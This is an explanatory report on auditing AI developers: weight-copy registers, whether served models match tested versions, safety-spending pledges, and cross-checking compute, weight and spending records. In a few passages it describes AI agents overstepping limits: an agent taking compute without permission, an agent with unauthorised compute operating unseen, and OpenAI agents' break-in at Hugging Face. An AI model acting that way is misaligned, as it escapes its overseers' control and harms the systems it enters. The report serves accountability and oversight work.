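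It is harder to verify that a cloud partner has deleted its copy of the weights. A deletion certificate comes from the party the auditor is checking, so she should also ask for the underlying logs. She could also try to restore the copy from the partner's backups. If the developer holds the only key to the partner's encrypted copies, it can make them unreadable by destroying the key, without relying on the partner.

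### Is the model in use the one that the developer tested?

An auditor also has to match the copies in the register to the version used in the developer's published safety tests. A developer could test one version and serve another, deliberately or because it updated the model later. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines whether an outsider could detect the difference.

The study scored nine companies that offer access to their own models and seven that host models for others. It used up to 29 questions, plus four more for the hosts. For each of the nine, it also tried to link the latest public safety evaluation to the model that customers receive. One person scored the companies using public documents and ordinary customer access, and a co-author then checked the evidence. Whenever every company scored zero on a question, the study included a specific search for counterexamples.

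Seven of the nine published numerical safety results, and all nine included a date or other version label in their models' names. But only Anthropic named the exact version it had evaluated, and Abraham and Bucknall gave Anthropic only partial credit. Some of its results for dangerous capabilities were the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards, so those figures didn't all describe the released model. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one evaluated.

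OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, for example, gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can select a dated version such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't specify which dated version produced the results. Names can also stay the same while the model changes. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over 19 months.

A zero in this study means that Abraham and Bucknall found no public evidence, not that a company had swapped its models. They also found a better method of identification at the hosting company Replicate, which identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can note the hash and return to the same version later, but still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

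An auditor inside the company can choose some serving machines herself, calculate the hash of the weights on each, and compare it with the hash in the evaluation report. If the developer compressed the model after testing it, the hashes will differ, and she needs the ancestry record to see what changed and whether anyone repeated the safety tests.

A developer can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, so matching the weights isn't enough. The developer can rewrite the instructions that the model receives with every request, replace a safety filter or send some requests to a different model. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models with default content filters that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. The deployment record should therefore list the version of each of these components next to the hash of the weights.

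Abraham and Bucknall propose that developers log any change to these components and disclose it within a fixed period. They would require a full re-evaluation only if the change altered the model's capabilities or refusals by more than a set amount. This seems reasonable, since repeating every test after every small change would be very expensive. However, the thresholds are only illustrative so far, and a developer could tune its system to stay within them on the chosen tests while its behaviour changed elsewhere.

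### What developers disclose about weight security

The public has had little information about how companies protect their weights. Sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including a commitment on weight security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues searched the companies' public documents for evidence that they had kept these commitments. For weight security, the researchers looked for cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on staff access.

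Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with evidence for two of the three measures. The paper gives the average as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results, but only 17% fits the other figures. If the three leaders met two measures each, Amazon and Google can have met only one each, which makes 8 out of a possible 48, or about 17%.

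These scores measure disclosure, not security. The companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how, and too much detail could help a thief. Wang and colleagues also point out that some signatories largely don't develop models. But at least one company had published something about each of the three measures, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

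The study covers documents only up to the end of 2024, so it doesn't show how the companies rank today. The main change since then is that California's SB 53 requires some developers to publish these practices, as will New York's RAISE Act from January 2027. Many of the 11 companies probably fall outside both laws. Even for the companies they cover, a published description is the developer's own account until an auditor tests it.

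### What the auditor could sign

The auditor of the invented developer could support a conclusion like this: "We confirmed the location and custodian of 14 copies of the model on 30 June. We tested approvals, key custody, user access and outgoing transfers for the preceding 12 months, and found one copy made without approval. We compared the list of storage systems with purchase and cloud records. We give no assurance that these are the only copies."

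The auditor could strengthen the first three sentences by scanning more often, testing more transfers or obtaining better evidence from the cloud partner. She would still need the last sentence, because a copy could have left before the audit period, or by a route that nobody measured, without appearing in any record she can inspect.

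## How can a claim about safety spending be checked?

An auditor can usually trace how much a developer spent on a project. It is harder to decide whether the project was safety work and what total to compare the spending with. Depending on those two choices, one developer could honestly report a safety share of 2.4% or 20%. The developer therefore needs to define in writing what counts as safety work and which total it is using, preferably before it makes the claim.

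### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, which it called superintelligence. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for research on aligning superintelligence. A shorter version of the promise, at the top of the announcement, commits the compute "to this effort" just after introducing the new team, so "this effort" could mean only that team's work.

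OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article, cited about half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and these sources said its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity between budgets. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

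The sources agree with Leike about the shortage, so his claim is hard to dismiss. But Kahn's article cites no allocation records, and one source told him that OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate the 20%. An auditor would have needed at least four definitions to test the pledge.

An auditor would first need to know how much compute "secured to date" covers. It could mean the chips that OpenAI was using in July 2023, or it could include capacity that suppliers had agreed to deliver later. Either way, the amount stays fixed at its 2023 level however much the company grows. If OpenAI's compute increased tenfold, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 2% of the new total.

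The period is even less clear. Kahn's source said the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 100 million chip-hours a year, the team could have expected 20 million in the first year under the first reading, 5 million under the second and perhaps 1 million under the third. An auditor who found in May 2024 that the team had used 2 million would report a serious shortfall under the first reading and none under the third.

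An auditor must also decide whose work counts. OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so under the longer version of the pledge, other teams' research on superintelligence alignment might count towards the 20%. Kahn's sources described only what the Superalignment team received, so the auditor would need the other teams' job logs to find out whether their research made up the rest. She should leave out safety work on existing models such as ChatGPT, because the announcement said the new team's work was in addition to it.

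A team may not use all the compute in its budget. For example, a team with a budget of 10 million chip-hours may use only 7 million because it has too few engineers or because its jobs wait behind more urgent ones. The auditor should report both numbers, along with any requests for compute that management refused, because these show whether the team lacked compute or didn't need more.

Sam Altman restated the pledge later in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* paraphrases him as promising at least 20% of the company's computing resources for safety measures. If the paraphrase is accurate, this is a different promise. Safety measures would include testing ChatGPT, which makes 20% easier to reach. But "computing resources" presumably means the current total, which makes 20% harder to reach if the company is growing. Without definitions of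 both terms, an outsider can't tell whether Altman strengthened or weakened the pledge.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development went to safety during one sample week, 13–20 July. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), the safety share covers work such as alignment, evaluations and interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

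Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Infobae, The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describe it as the share of compute for AI-run research that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-run research, which would not measure safety spending.

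The first reading is much more likely. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Bloomberg) that safety took 6% to 12%, depending on the type of research, which fits only the first reading. EconoTimes published its version more than five weeks after the others.

An auditor could also test a consequence of the first reading. If AI-driven research is part of the total, and 12% of it is safety work, then it can account for at most half of all research compute, because otherwise its safety work alone would exceed 6% of the total. For example, if AI-driven research used a quarter of the compute, its safety work would make up 3% of the total. Safety work would then have to take up 4% of the remaining three-quarters to supply the other 3%.

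According to The Indian Express, Anthropic calls its figures conservative because when compute advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that compute as capability work. This is a cautious way to treat ties, but a project judged to be 60% safety presumably counts as safety in full, and Anthropic's own staff or models have to make that judgement. The 6% figure could therefore be too low or too high, depending on how many projects fall just above or below the halfway mark.

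One week may also be unrepresentative. Suppose a developer uses 12% of its research compute for safety in the four weeks a year when it tests a new model for release, and 3% in the other 48. Its average for the year is 3.7%, but it could truthfully publish 12% by picking the right week. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this. An auditor can avoid the problem by picking the week herself or, since the logs are electronic, by using the whole year.

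Anthropic plans to repeat the measurements regularly and to have outside evaluators monitor figures like these. It has promised to embed those evaluators in the company. Their monitoring would be a much better test than any press account, provided they can see the job logs and not only the totals.

### Money, compute or people?

Company accounts would be a natural place to look for safety spending, since auditors already check them. But Reuters found no figure for safety research in a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic filed a public version in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* includes a breakdown of that version, which separates the cost of serving customers from the rest of the compute bill but has no line for safety. All of Anthropic's work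 draws on one pool of compute, and the company doesn't explain how it divides that pool between customers and research.

The breakdown does help to estimate safety's share of total compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute costs in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If 6% of that went to safety, safety took about 4% of the company's total compute. This estimate is rough because the sample week fell just after that half-year and not all internal use is research.

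A developer may also want different figures for different readers. In his thezvi review of the filing, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic downplays its willingness to pay real costs for safety. Investors may see safety research as an expense that earns nothing, while customers and politicians may want more of it. A company could therefore use a narrow definition of safety spending in its prospectus and a broad one in its safety report. An auditor should ask for both figures and reconcile them.

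Measuring safety spending in money combines salaries, compute and outside contracts in one figure, but that figure depends on what the company decides to charge its safety team for using its chips. Ten million chip-hours add $20 million to safety spending at $2 per chip-hour and $40 million at $4, for the same work. The auditor should check that every team pays the same rate for the same type of chip.

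Measuring safety spending in compute avoids the question of price, and a developer can measure compute almost continuously. But compute is a poor measure of research that depends mainly on people, as Anthropic acknowledges. A group that studies how a company makes release decisions may do important work without using any AI chips. A developer could also meet a target in chip-hours by giving its safety team the oldest chips, so the auditor should adjust for how much work each type of chip can do.

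Headcount is the easiest measure for outsiders to estimate, for example by counting job titles on public profiles. The resulting count can be too high or too low, because a "safety engineer" may spend most of her time on ordinary product testing and a "research scientist" may spend half of his on alignment. Even an accurate count is a poor measure of what the staff can do. The Superalignment team had about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it, and one of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

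Headcount is also becoming less informative as AI does more of the research. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures to track this change, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as compute, and how researchers divide their time. If a company replaced half its safety researchers with agents, its headcount would suggest that it had cut safety work, but these two measures might show that it had only changed how it does the work.

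### Work that serves two purposes

The hardest projects to classify are those that make a model both safer and more capable. For example, a method that helps a model notice its own mistakes could make it more honest and also better at writing software. Many safety researchers would be happy to work on this, as would the product team.

Suppose a developer uses 250 units of compute at $10 million each. Of these, 100 are for research, including six mainly for safety and 14 that serve safety and other purposes. The developer also employs 1,000 technical staff at $500,000 each, of whom 100 work mainly on safety and another 100 on projects that serve safety and other purposes. These numbers are invented.

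| What counts as safety | Share of research compute | Share of all compute | Share of technical staff | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only work that is mainly safety | 6% | 2.4% | 10% | 3.7% |
| That work plus projects that serve both purposes | 20% | 8% | 20% | 10% |

The lowest figure in the table is 2.4% and the highest is 20%, more than eight times as large. Both are calculated correctly from the same records. If this developer had promised "20% of our compute" to safety, it could claim success by counting every dual-purpose project as safety and leaving the 150 units it used outside research out of the total.

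The developer could instead divide the 14 units between the two purposes. An even split would give it a safety share of 13% of research compute. But there is no obvious reason for an even split, and a manager who has to meet a target could argue for 80:20 on nearly every project. Publishing the 14 units as a separate category would be better. Readers could then apply their own rule, and the auditor would have to check two boundaries instead of a percentage for each project.

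In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a stricter rule than Anthropic's, under which a project would count as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. They want to verify that companies have slowed down capabilities research, so they worry mainly about a company disguising such research as something else. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, but they think the exact wording doesn't matter much as long as a company can't use compute outside the capabilities category to make its models much more capable.

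That is a sensible rule for a slowdown, but it could be harmful in a spending pledge. A safety team would get no credit for a technique that made models much safer and slightly more useful, so it might choose a less valuable project that counted in full. If Anthropic's rule were used for a slowdown, a company could continue a lot of capabilities research inside projects that were mainly about safety. An auditor can apply either rule, but she shouldn't accept a figure that a developer calculated for one purpose as evidence for the other.

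A similar question is whether to count safety work outside research, such as running classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse. In an example disclosure, Dean and Larsen give these classifiers 4% of all compute and safety research without capabilities effects another 4%. Counting both would raise the safety share from 4% to 8%. But the compute for classifiers rises with the number of customers, so a developer could report more safety compute because its sales grew, without doing any more research.

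### Designing the audit

Auditors have experience checking whether money was spent on a particular purpose. Charities receive grants restricted to a named project, companies claim tax credits for research, and issuers of green bonds promise to spend the proceeds on environmental projects. In each case auditors can easily confirm the payment, but its purpose is open to argument, so these audits offer some useful methods for checking safety spending.

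The first step is a written definition of safety spending that covers the four terms OpenAI left open and gives examples of projects that are hard to classify. The developer should publish the definition before the reporting period begins, and the auditor should check that the developer's staff can apply it consistently. If the developer changes the definition during the period, it should publish figures under both versions.

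The auditor then needs a list of all the work, including work that nobody has labelled as safety. Dean and Larsen propose a log that records each job's chip-hours, the type of chip, its owner, the code and data it used, and any AI agent that started it. Once she has reconciled the log's total chip-hours with the developer's capacity, she can start sampling jobs.

Dean and Larsen propose publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used. An auditor can sample projects the same way to estimate how much compute the developer has misclassified.

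Suppose she draws 30 projects this way from the invented developer's six units and decides that three were ordinary product work. Her best estimate is that 10% of the compute has the wrong label, which reduces the six units to 5.4. Because the sample is small, the true share of wrong labels could plausibly be anything from 2% to 27% (a 95% confidence interval), which would put the right figure between 4.4 and 5.9 units. If she drew 300 projects and found 30 wrong labels, the range would narrow to about 5.2 to 5.6 units.

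The people who reclassify the sample shouldn't know which label the developer chose. Two of them should work separately, so that the auditor can see how often they agree. A high rate of agreement can be misleading, though. If each reviewer labels 10% of projects as safety purely at random, they will still agree 82% of the time, because both will usually choose "not safety". Suppose they agree on 85 out of 100 projects. To allow for chance, the auditor can calculate a score known as Cohen's kappa:

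(85 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82) = 0.17

A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. With a score of 0.17, the auditor should conclude that the definition is too vague to support any precise figure and ask the developer to rewrite the definition.

AI models could classify far more projects than people can, and Dean and Larsen would use both. But if the developer's own model does the classifying, the result isn't independent. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced. An auditor could use a different company's model for a first pass and have people check a sample of its answers, including those where it was most confident.

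The rules for American federal grants offer a good precedent for checking staff time. Under these rules, employers can't support salary costs with a budget estimate alone. They need records of the work people did, and the records must cover all of each person's work, not only the part the grant paid for. This makes it harder to charge the same hours twice. If an AI developer claims that an engineer spent 60% of her time on safety, the auditor should ask what she did with the other 40%, then compare the answer with her code, her project records and what her colleagues remember.

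### Has anything changed except the label?

A developer can double its reported safety spending without doing any new work by relabeling existing projects. The auditor can look for projects whose label changed while their staff, code and data stayed the same. She can also check how a project's results are used. If a data set labeled as safety work is used directly to train the next commercial model, she should ask whether the project belongs in the dual-purpose category.

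The auditor then needs a fair comparison with earlier years. Suppose a developer promises to raise safety's share of research compute from 6% to 12%, and a year later reports that it has done so. The auditor discovers that the developer now counts refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests, as safety. Last year the developer counted the same training as product work.

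| Research compute, in units | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| All research | 100 | 125 |
| Safety under the old definition | 6 (6%) | 8 (6.4%) |
| Refusal training | 6 | 7 |
| **Safety under the new definition** | **12 (12%)** | **15 (12%)** |

The developer compared last year's 6%, measured under the old definition, with this year's 12%, measured under the new one. Under the old definition the share rose only from 6% to 6.4%, and under the new one it didn't rise. The new definition may well be better, since refusal training is arguably safety work. But the reported increase comes almost entirely from the change in definition, so the developer hasn't really kept its promise.

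The American research tax credit rewards spending above a base amount, which depends on the company's own history. The aim is to encourage new research instead of paying for research that the company would have done anyway. An auditor can't know for certain what a developer would have spent on safety without its pledge, but she can compare its spending with its earlier plans and budgets.

Green bonds show why separate bank accounts aren't enough. A company can put the money from a bond in a separate account, spend all of it on a wind farm and have an auditor confirm every payment. But if the company had already planned to pay for the wind farm from its ordinary budget, the bond has freed that part of the budget for something else. Similarly, a developer that receives a $50 million donation for safety research could spend all of it as promised while cutting its own safety budget by $50 million.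 The auditor therefore has to check the developer's total safety spending, not only how it spent the donation.

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would fail if companies tried hard to cheat, but that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. In their example, capabilities research takes 64% of all compute, so an error of that size would still leave a useful estimate. But if the 6% is a share of all compute, it is larger than the 4% that goes to research without capabilities effects. The method may therefore be useless for small categories, which probably include safety at most developers.

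Dean and Larsen propose that each disclosure include an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, which is especially important for safety spending. They also want companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements carry a penalty, starting with the safety frameworks that California requires and later moving to financial reports. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the numbers more carefully. Employees could still mislead the board, and staff could still gradually choose labels that make the figures look better without anyone deciding to lie.

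### What did the money achieve?

Verified spending measures a developer's effort, but a developer can spend a lot on research that doesn't work. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's draft prospectus described the returns on its safety investments as currently unclear. That is reasonable to tell investors, but it is also unclear how much the spending reduces risk.

Higher safety spending can be a sign of worse management. If two teams run the same safety experiment, and one uses 2 million chip-hours while the other writes more efficient code and uses 1 million, the first team has spent twice as much for the same result. A developer short of its spending target in December might also run a huge experiment that nobody needs, much as government departments sometimes rush to spend their budgets before the year ends.

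Too little compute can prevent useful research. The Superalignment team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, despite the compute shortage its members described. But without enough chips, the team couldn't find out whether its other ideas were better or worse. Spending is worth checking because it shows whether researchers had the chance to succeed.

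Issuers of green bonds often report on the environmental effects of their projects separately from how they spent the money. An AI developer could similarly list the safety tests it planned, which ones it completed, what problems they found and whether it fixed those problems before releasing the model. An auditor could check most of that list against test reports and release records. Estimating how much risk this work avoided would be much harder. A wind farm's owner can estimate how many tonnes of carbon dioxide the farm saves, but AI safety researchers have no agreed unit for comparing an interpretability project with a better misuse filter.

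## Can the three records be checked against one another?

The compute ledger, the weight register and the safety accounts can be checked against one another if they share identifiers. Checking each one separately can miss problems that appear only when they are compared. For example, the ledger may show the right hours for a job and the safety accounts may show the right cost, even though the resulting model is being sold as a product. An auditor would notice this only if she traced the job to the weight register.

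### Following one checkpoint

Auditors can check the three records against one another mainly by using three identifiers: the scheduler's job numbers, the finance team's project codes and the hashes of the model files. The register should give the number of the job that produced each file, the ledger should give the project charged for each job, and the safety accounts should list what each project produced.

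Suppose the register lists job 8812 as the source of a checkpoint whose hash starts with 7c41. The ledger shows that job 8812 used 512 chips for 90 hours, or 46,080 chip-hours, charged to project S-14. At $2 per chip-hour, the safety accounts should show a charge of $92,160 to S-14. The project's file should list a research report and the checkpoint the auditor started with, 7c41.

The auditor needs to trace in both directions and pick her starting points from the systems instead of from the records she is testing.

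| Starting point | Trace to | What this can catch |
|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint on a storage server | Register entry, training job, chips | Weights of unknown origin |
| A job in the scheduler's log | Project, payer and the files it wrote | Compute that nobody admits to using, unregistered files |
| A charge in the safety accounts | Job or staff time, then an output | Charges for work that never happened |
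| A commercial model | Earlier versions, their jobs and who paid | Product work on the safety budget |

Entries in the three records rarely match one to one. A large model may come from hundreds of computing jobs, and a failed job may leave no checkpoint. If two projects share a job, their shares of its hours should add up to 100%, or the developer could charge the same hours twice. Salaries have no job number, so the auditor has to trace them to code, reports and other work.

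Published proposals already cover parts of this scheme. Scher and Thiergart thought that developers could introduce compute accounting, which links declared jobs to chips, in less than a year, though they rated its feasibility as only medium. Baker and colleagues describe a stronger link, in which software on the chips would issue a certificate for each job showing the chip-hours it used. Petrie and colleagues propose hardware receipts that could also cover the work of answering customers, which could connect a model in use to the register.

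The link to safety spending is less developed. Dean and Larsen's proposed job log would record an owner for each job, but they designed it to measure how a company divides its compute, not to trace money to a checkpoint. Joining all three records would extend ordinary accounting practice, and there is no published standard for it.

### Three exceptions in an invented audit

The developer with 20,000 chips had 1.2 million unexplained chip-hours in its compute balance for one quarter. Its auditor now checks the records against one another and finds three exceptions.

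| Exception | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint with no training job | The developer downloaded another company's open model and didn't record the source | It trained the model on undeclared chips | Compare the hash with published models, then search older logs and cloud bills |
| A job of 600,000 chip-hours with no project | Engineers were testing new chips | Somebody ran a secret job, or an AI agent took the compute without permission | Find out whose credentials started the job and what files it wrote |
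| A safety-funded job whose output became a commercial model | The product team adopted a successful piece of research | The developer charged product development to safety | Compare the project proposal with release plans from before the job began |

The auditor can calculate whether the unexplained chip-hours were enough to train the checkpoint. Its documentation lists 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, so training took about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even with 8-bit numbers and 60% utilisation, that would need almost 4.2 million chip-hours. The residual and the job without a project total only 1.8 million. Either another company trained the model, or the developer trained it in another quarter, used other chips, or overstated its declared jobs. A match with a published hash would show where the weights came from. Without a match, the auditor should treat undeclared chips as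 a serious possibility.

The 600,000 chip-hours aren't part of the residual, because the scheduler logged a job. At 40% utilisation they could supply about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. That is too little to train the mystery checkpoint from scratch but enough to fine-tune it, so the first two exceptions may have the same cause. The auditor should look for large files that the job wrote and compare them with the checkpoint. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could encode a model inside output that looks harmless, so the auditor can't rule out a file by its name and format alone.

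A compute job with no project code might have been run by an AI agent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent with unauthorised compute could keep operating, or expand its activity, without anyone knowing. The paper also cites METR's finding that developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal compute use. A missing code may therefore mean very little at a company with poor tracking, but it is much stranger at one where every other job has a code.

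The third job used 300,000 chip-hours on a method for reducing false statements, and the developer released a model built from its checkpoint six weeks later. If a release plan written before the job already depended on that checkpoint, the work was at least partly product development. If the product team asked for the checkpoint only after seeing the results, the safety label may have been fair. The auditor should get the dates from the documents' version histories, since a manager could supply an edited copy. The developer reported one million safety chip-hours for the quarter, so moving this job to the dual-purpose category would reduce that total by 30%.

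One commercial model derived from a safety-funded model may be a coincidence, so she should then search the whole register for similar cases, which she can do in minutes.

### When all the records agree

Agreement among the three records is weak evidence that they are accurate if one system generates them all. For example, if the scheduler automatically copies each job's number and project code into the register and the accounts, all three records will omit any job the scheduler never logged and repeat any false project code.

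The same problem arises with documents and interviews. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risks in 2025, all its non-public evidence came from Anthropic, in the form of existing internal materials, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. METR also had some independent evidence about capabilities from its own earlier estimates of what some Claude models could do. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the risk report it examined, from February 2026, relies substantially on non-public evidence such as Anthropic's internal monitoring and a survey of how staff use its models. METR tries to indicate which of its conclusions depend on such evidence, which helps readers judge the review but doesn't make the evidence independent.

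Managers can also make false records agree. A chief executive who wants to meet a safety target could tell the finance team to charge a product job to safety, then have an engineer change the project code in the scheduler to match. Dividing these duties between two people gives no protection if both do as they are told. Auditors call this *management override*, and they can look for it by listing every project code that was changed after its job had finished and who requested the change. A cluster of changes in the last week of the quarter, all raising safety spending, would be very suspicious.

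Written approvals don't prove that the safety work was done either. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 data breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling procedures, but attackers exploited known vulnerabilities that it had failed to patch.

The records also omit resources outside the company they cover. A sister company might train a model, or a contractor might keep a copy of the weights, without creating a discrepancy in the developer's records. The auditor therefore needs a list of affiliates and contractors, and her report should name the companies she examined.

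### Evidence that is harder to arrange

When records share a source, the most direct remedy is to confirm them with an outside party. The auditor could ask a cloud provider how many chip-hours the developer used, which account paid for them and what large files the developer still stores there. That one request would test all three records if the provider answers from its own systems.

Unannounced tests make it harder for a developer to prepare a consistent story. Charnock and colleagues list visits at the evaluator's discretion as one option for timing an assessment. An auditor could pick a running job without notice and immediately ask which project it belongs to, who is paying for it and what it is expected to produce. At the end of the quarter, she could check whether the records still match those answers.

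If the developer sends the auditor a hash of its logs each day, the auditor can detect any later change to them. Giving the three record systems different administrators would also make it harder to rewrite them all consistently. The developer can still correct mistakes, but each correction will be visible to the auditor.

Staff may know what a job was really for, or that a manager asked them to relabel it, but they have to feel safe enough to say so. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026, and a spokesperson said they had broken rules on handling sensitive company information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his description.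 Whoever is right, an auditor in that situation shouldn't treat an interview that raises no concerns as evidence that nothing is wrong.

Brundage and colleagues suggest protected whistleblowing channels and even rewards for whistleblowers. They also think auditors should draw adverse conclusions if a company refuses access without adequate justification. In the invented audit, the developer then couldn't avoid questions about the job that has no project just by declaring its log confidential.

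### What each assurance level would require

The table applies the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose to the three records. The joint checks in the third column extend their proposal, and the costs are loose estimates from the paper.

| Level | Relevant evidence | Joint check | What it could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Company statements about training, tests of one system | Compare the statements with one another | Undisclosed runs and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
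| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of training logs, compute allocation records, staff interviews | Trace a sample of checkpoints, jobs and charges in both directions | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin, access to any system or decision | Match every job and checkpoint throughout the year | Compromised monitoring, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
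| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, evidence from the hardware, unannounced inspections | Repeat the matching from evidence that the developer can't alter | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

If a developer keeps 300 checkpoints and an AAL-2 auditor traces 30 of them at random, she has a 10% chance of finding the unexplained one. At AAL-3 she would check them all. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about compute largely on trust, because compute accounting is technically difficult.

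At AAL-4, several independently chosen teams would work without relying on one another. They would destroy some chips in testing to look for tampering and attack their own verification tools to find weaknesses. In January 2026 the paper suggested that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

### How much does the auditor need to see?

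Auditors sometimes need something other than more access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying how much of a model's inner workings each network could access, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The networks audited models, so the results apply to company records only by analogy.

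In one task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. Making more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger auditor networks, while seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because that difference depends on averages of the model's outputs.

The next task was to detect a developer that answered a query with the model's genuine response to a different one. The study scored auditors on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the model's final prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. Seeing the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average. Seeing the model's last internal layer added another 0.06, and seeing the first internal layer added another 0.05.

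In a third task, auditors tried to detect lies told by four language models. They scored 0.92 on average with one internal layer and 100 transcripts, 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, and 0.98 with one layer and 3,000 transcripts. Seeing more layers added very little. With all the data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they hadn't trained on.

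The second task is the closest to checking records, because a developer could hand over a genuine log from the wrong job. An auditor who has only totals may not be helped by more totals. She needs some of the underlying entries, though perhaps not all of them. Goyal and colleagues argue that rules for audits should specify access, data and compute together, and suggest studying logs and documentation in the same way. Such a study would be useful because their first two tasks used small models trained on artificial data.

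Real investigations also run short of time and computing power. METR and Redwood Research planned to investigate OpenAI's agents' break-in at Hugging Face for two days at OpenAI, but the work took six. According to Charnock and colleagues, they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help. That is within the estimated price range for an entire AAL-1 audit. The AI agents doing the analysis were often unreliable, and the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

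On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

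The reported exceptions don't include job logs or budgets, so METR could presumably ask for both if they bear on its work. The exception for architecture could be a problem, because estimating a model's training compute requires knowing how many parameters it uses. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about leaks, since the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details after internal approval if the stakes justify it. The six evaluators work separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

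### What internal auditors can do

An internal auditor could do much of the matching between the three records before an outside auditor arrives. Gomez and colleagues divide the work an internal auditor could do into audits of models, the systems around them, and governance. Checking the records against one another is mostly a system audit, which ordinary IT auditors can do with less specialist help. Testing whether managers can override controls is part of a governance audit. The board has to approve the internal auditor's plan because the managers she is checking might otherwise decide what she looks at.

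The company can combine its own audit staff with outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues think this offers the best balance of independence, expertise and security, because only the internal team has to open the most sensitive files. The specialists can work from checked answers and summaries. But this brings back the common-source problem, because the specialists rely on the company's account of its own records.

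A sensible arrangement would be for the internal team to match all the identifiers and keep a list of exceptions, including those it has resolved. The outside auditor would repeat some of the matches from starting points she chose, and review how the team resolved the exceptions. Nobody should audit a system they recently helped design, so an engineer who moves from the scheduler team to internal audit would have to let someone else audit the scheduler for a while.

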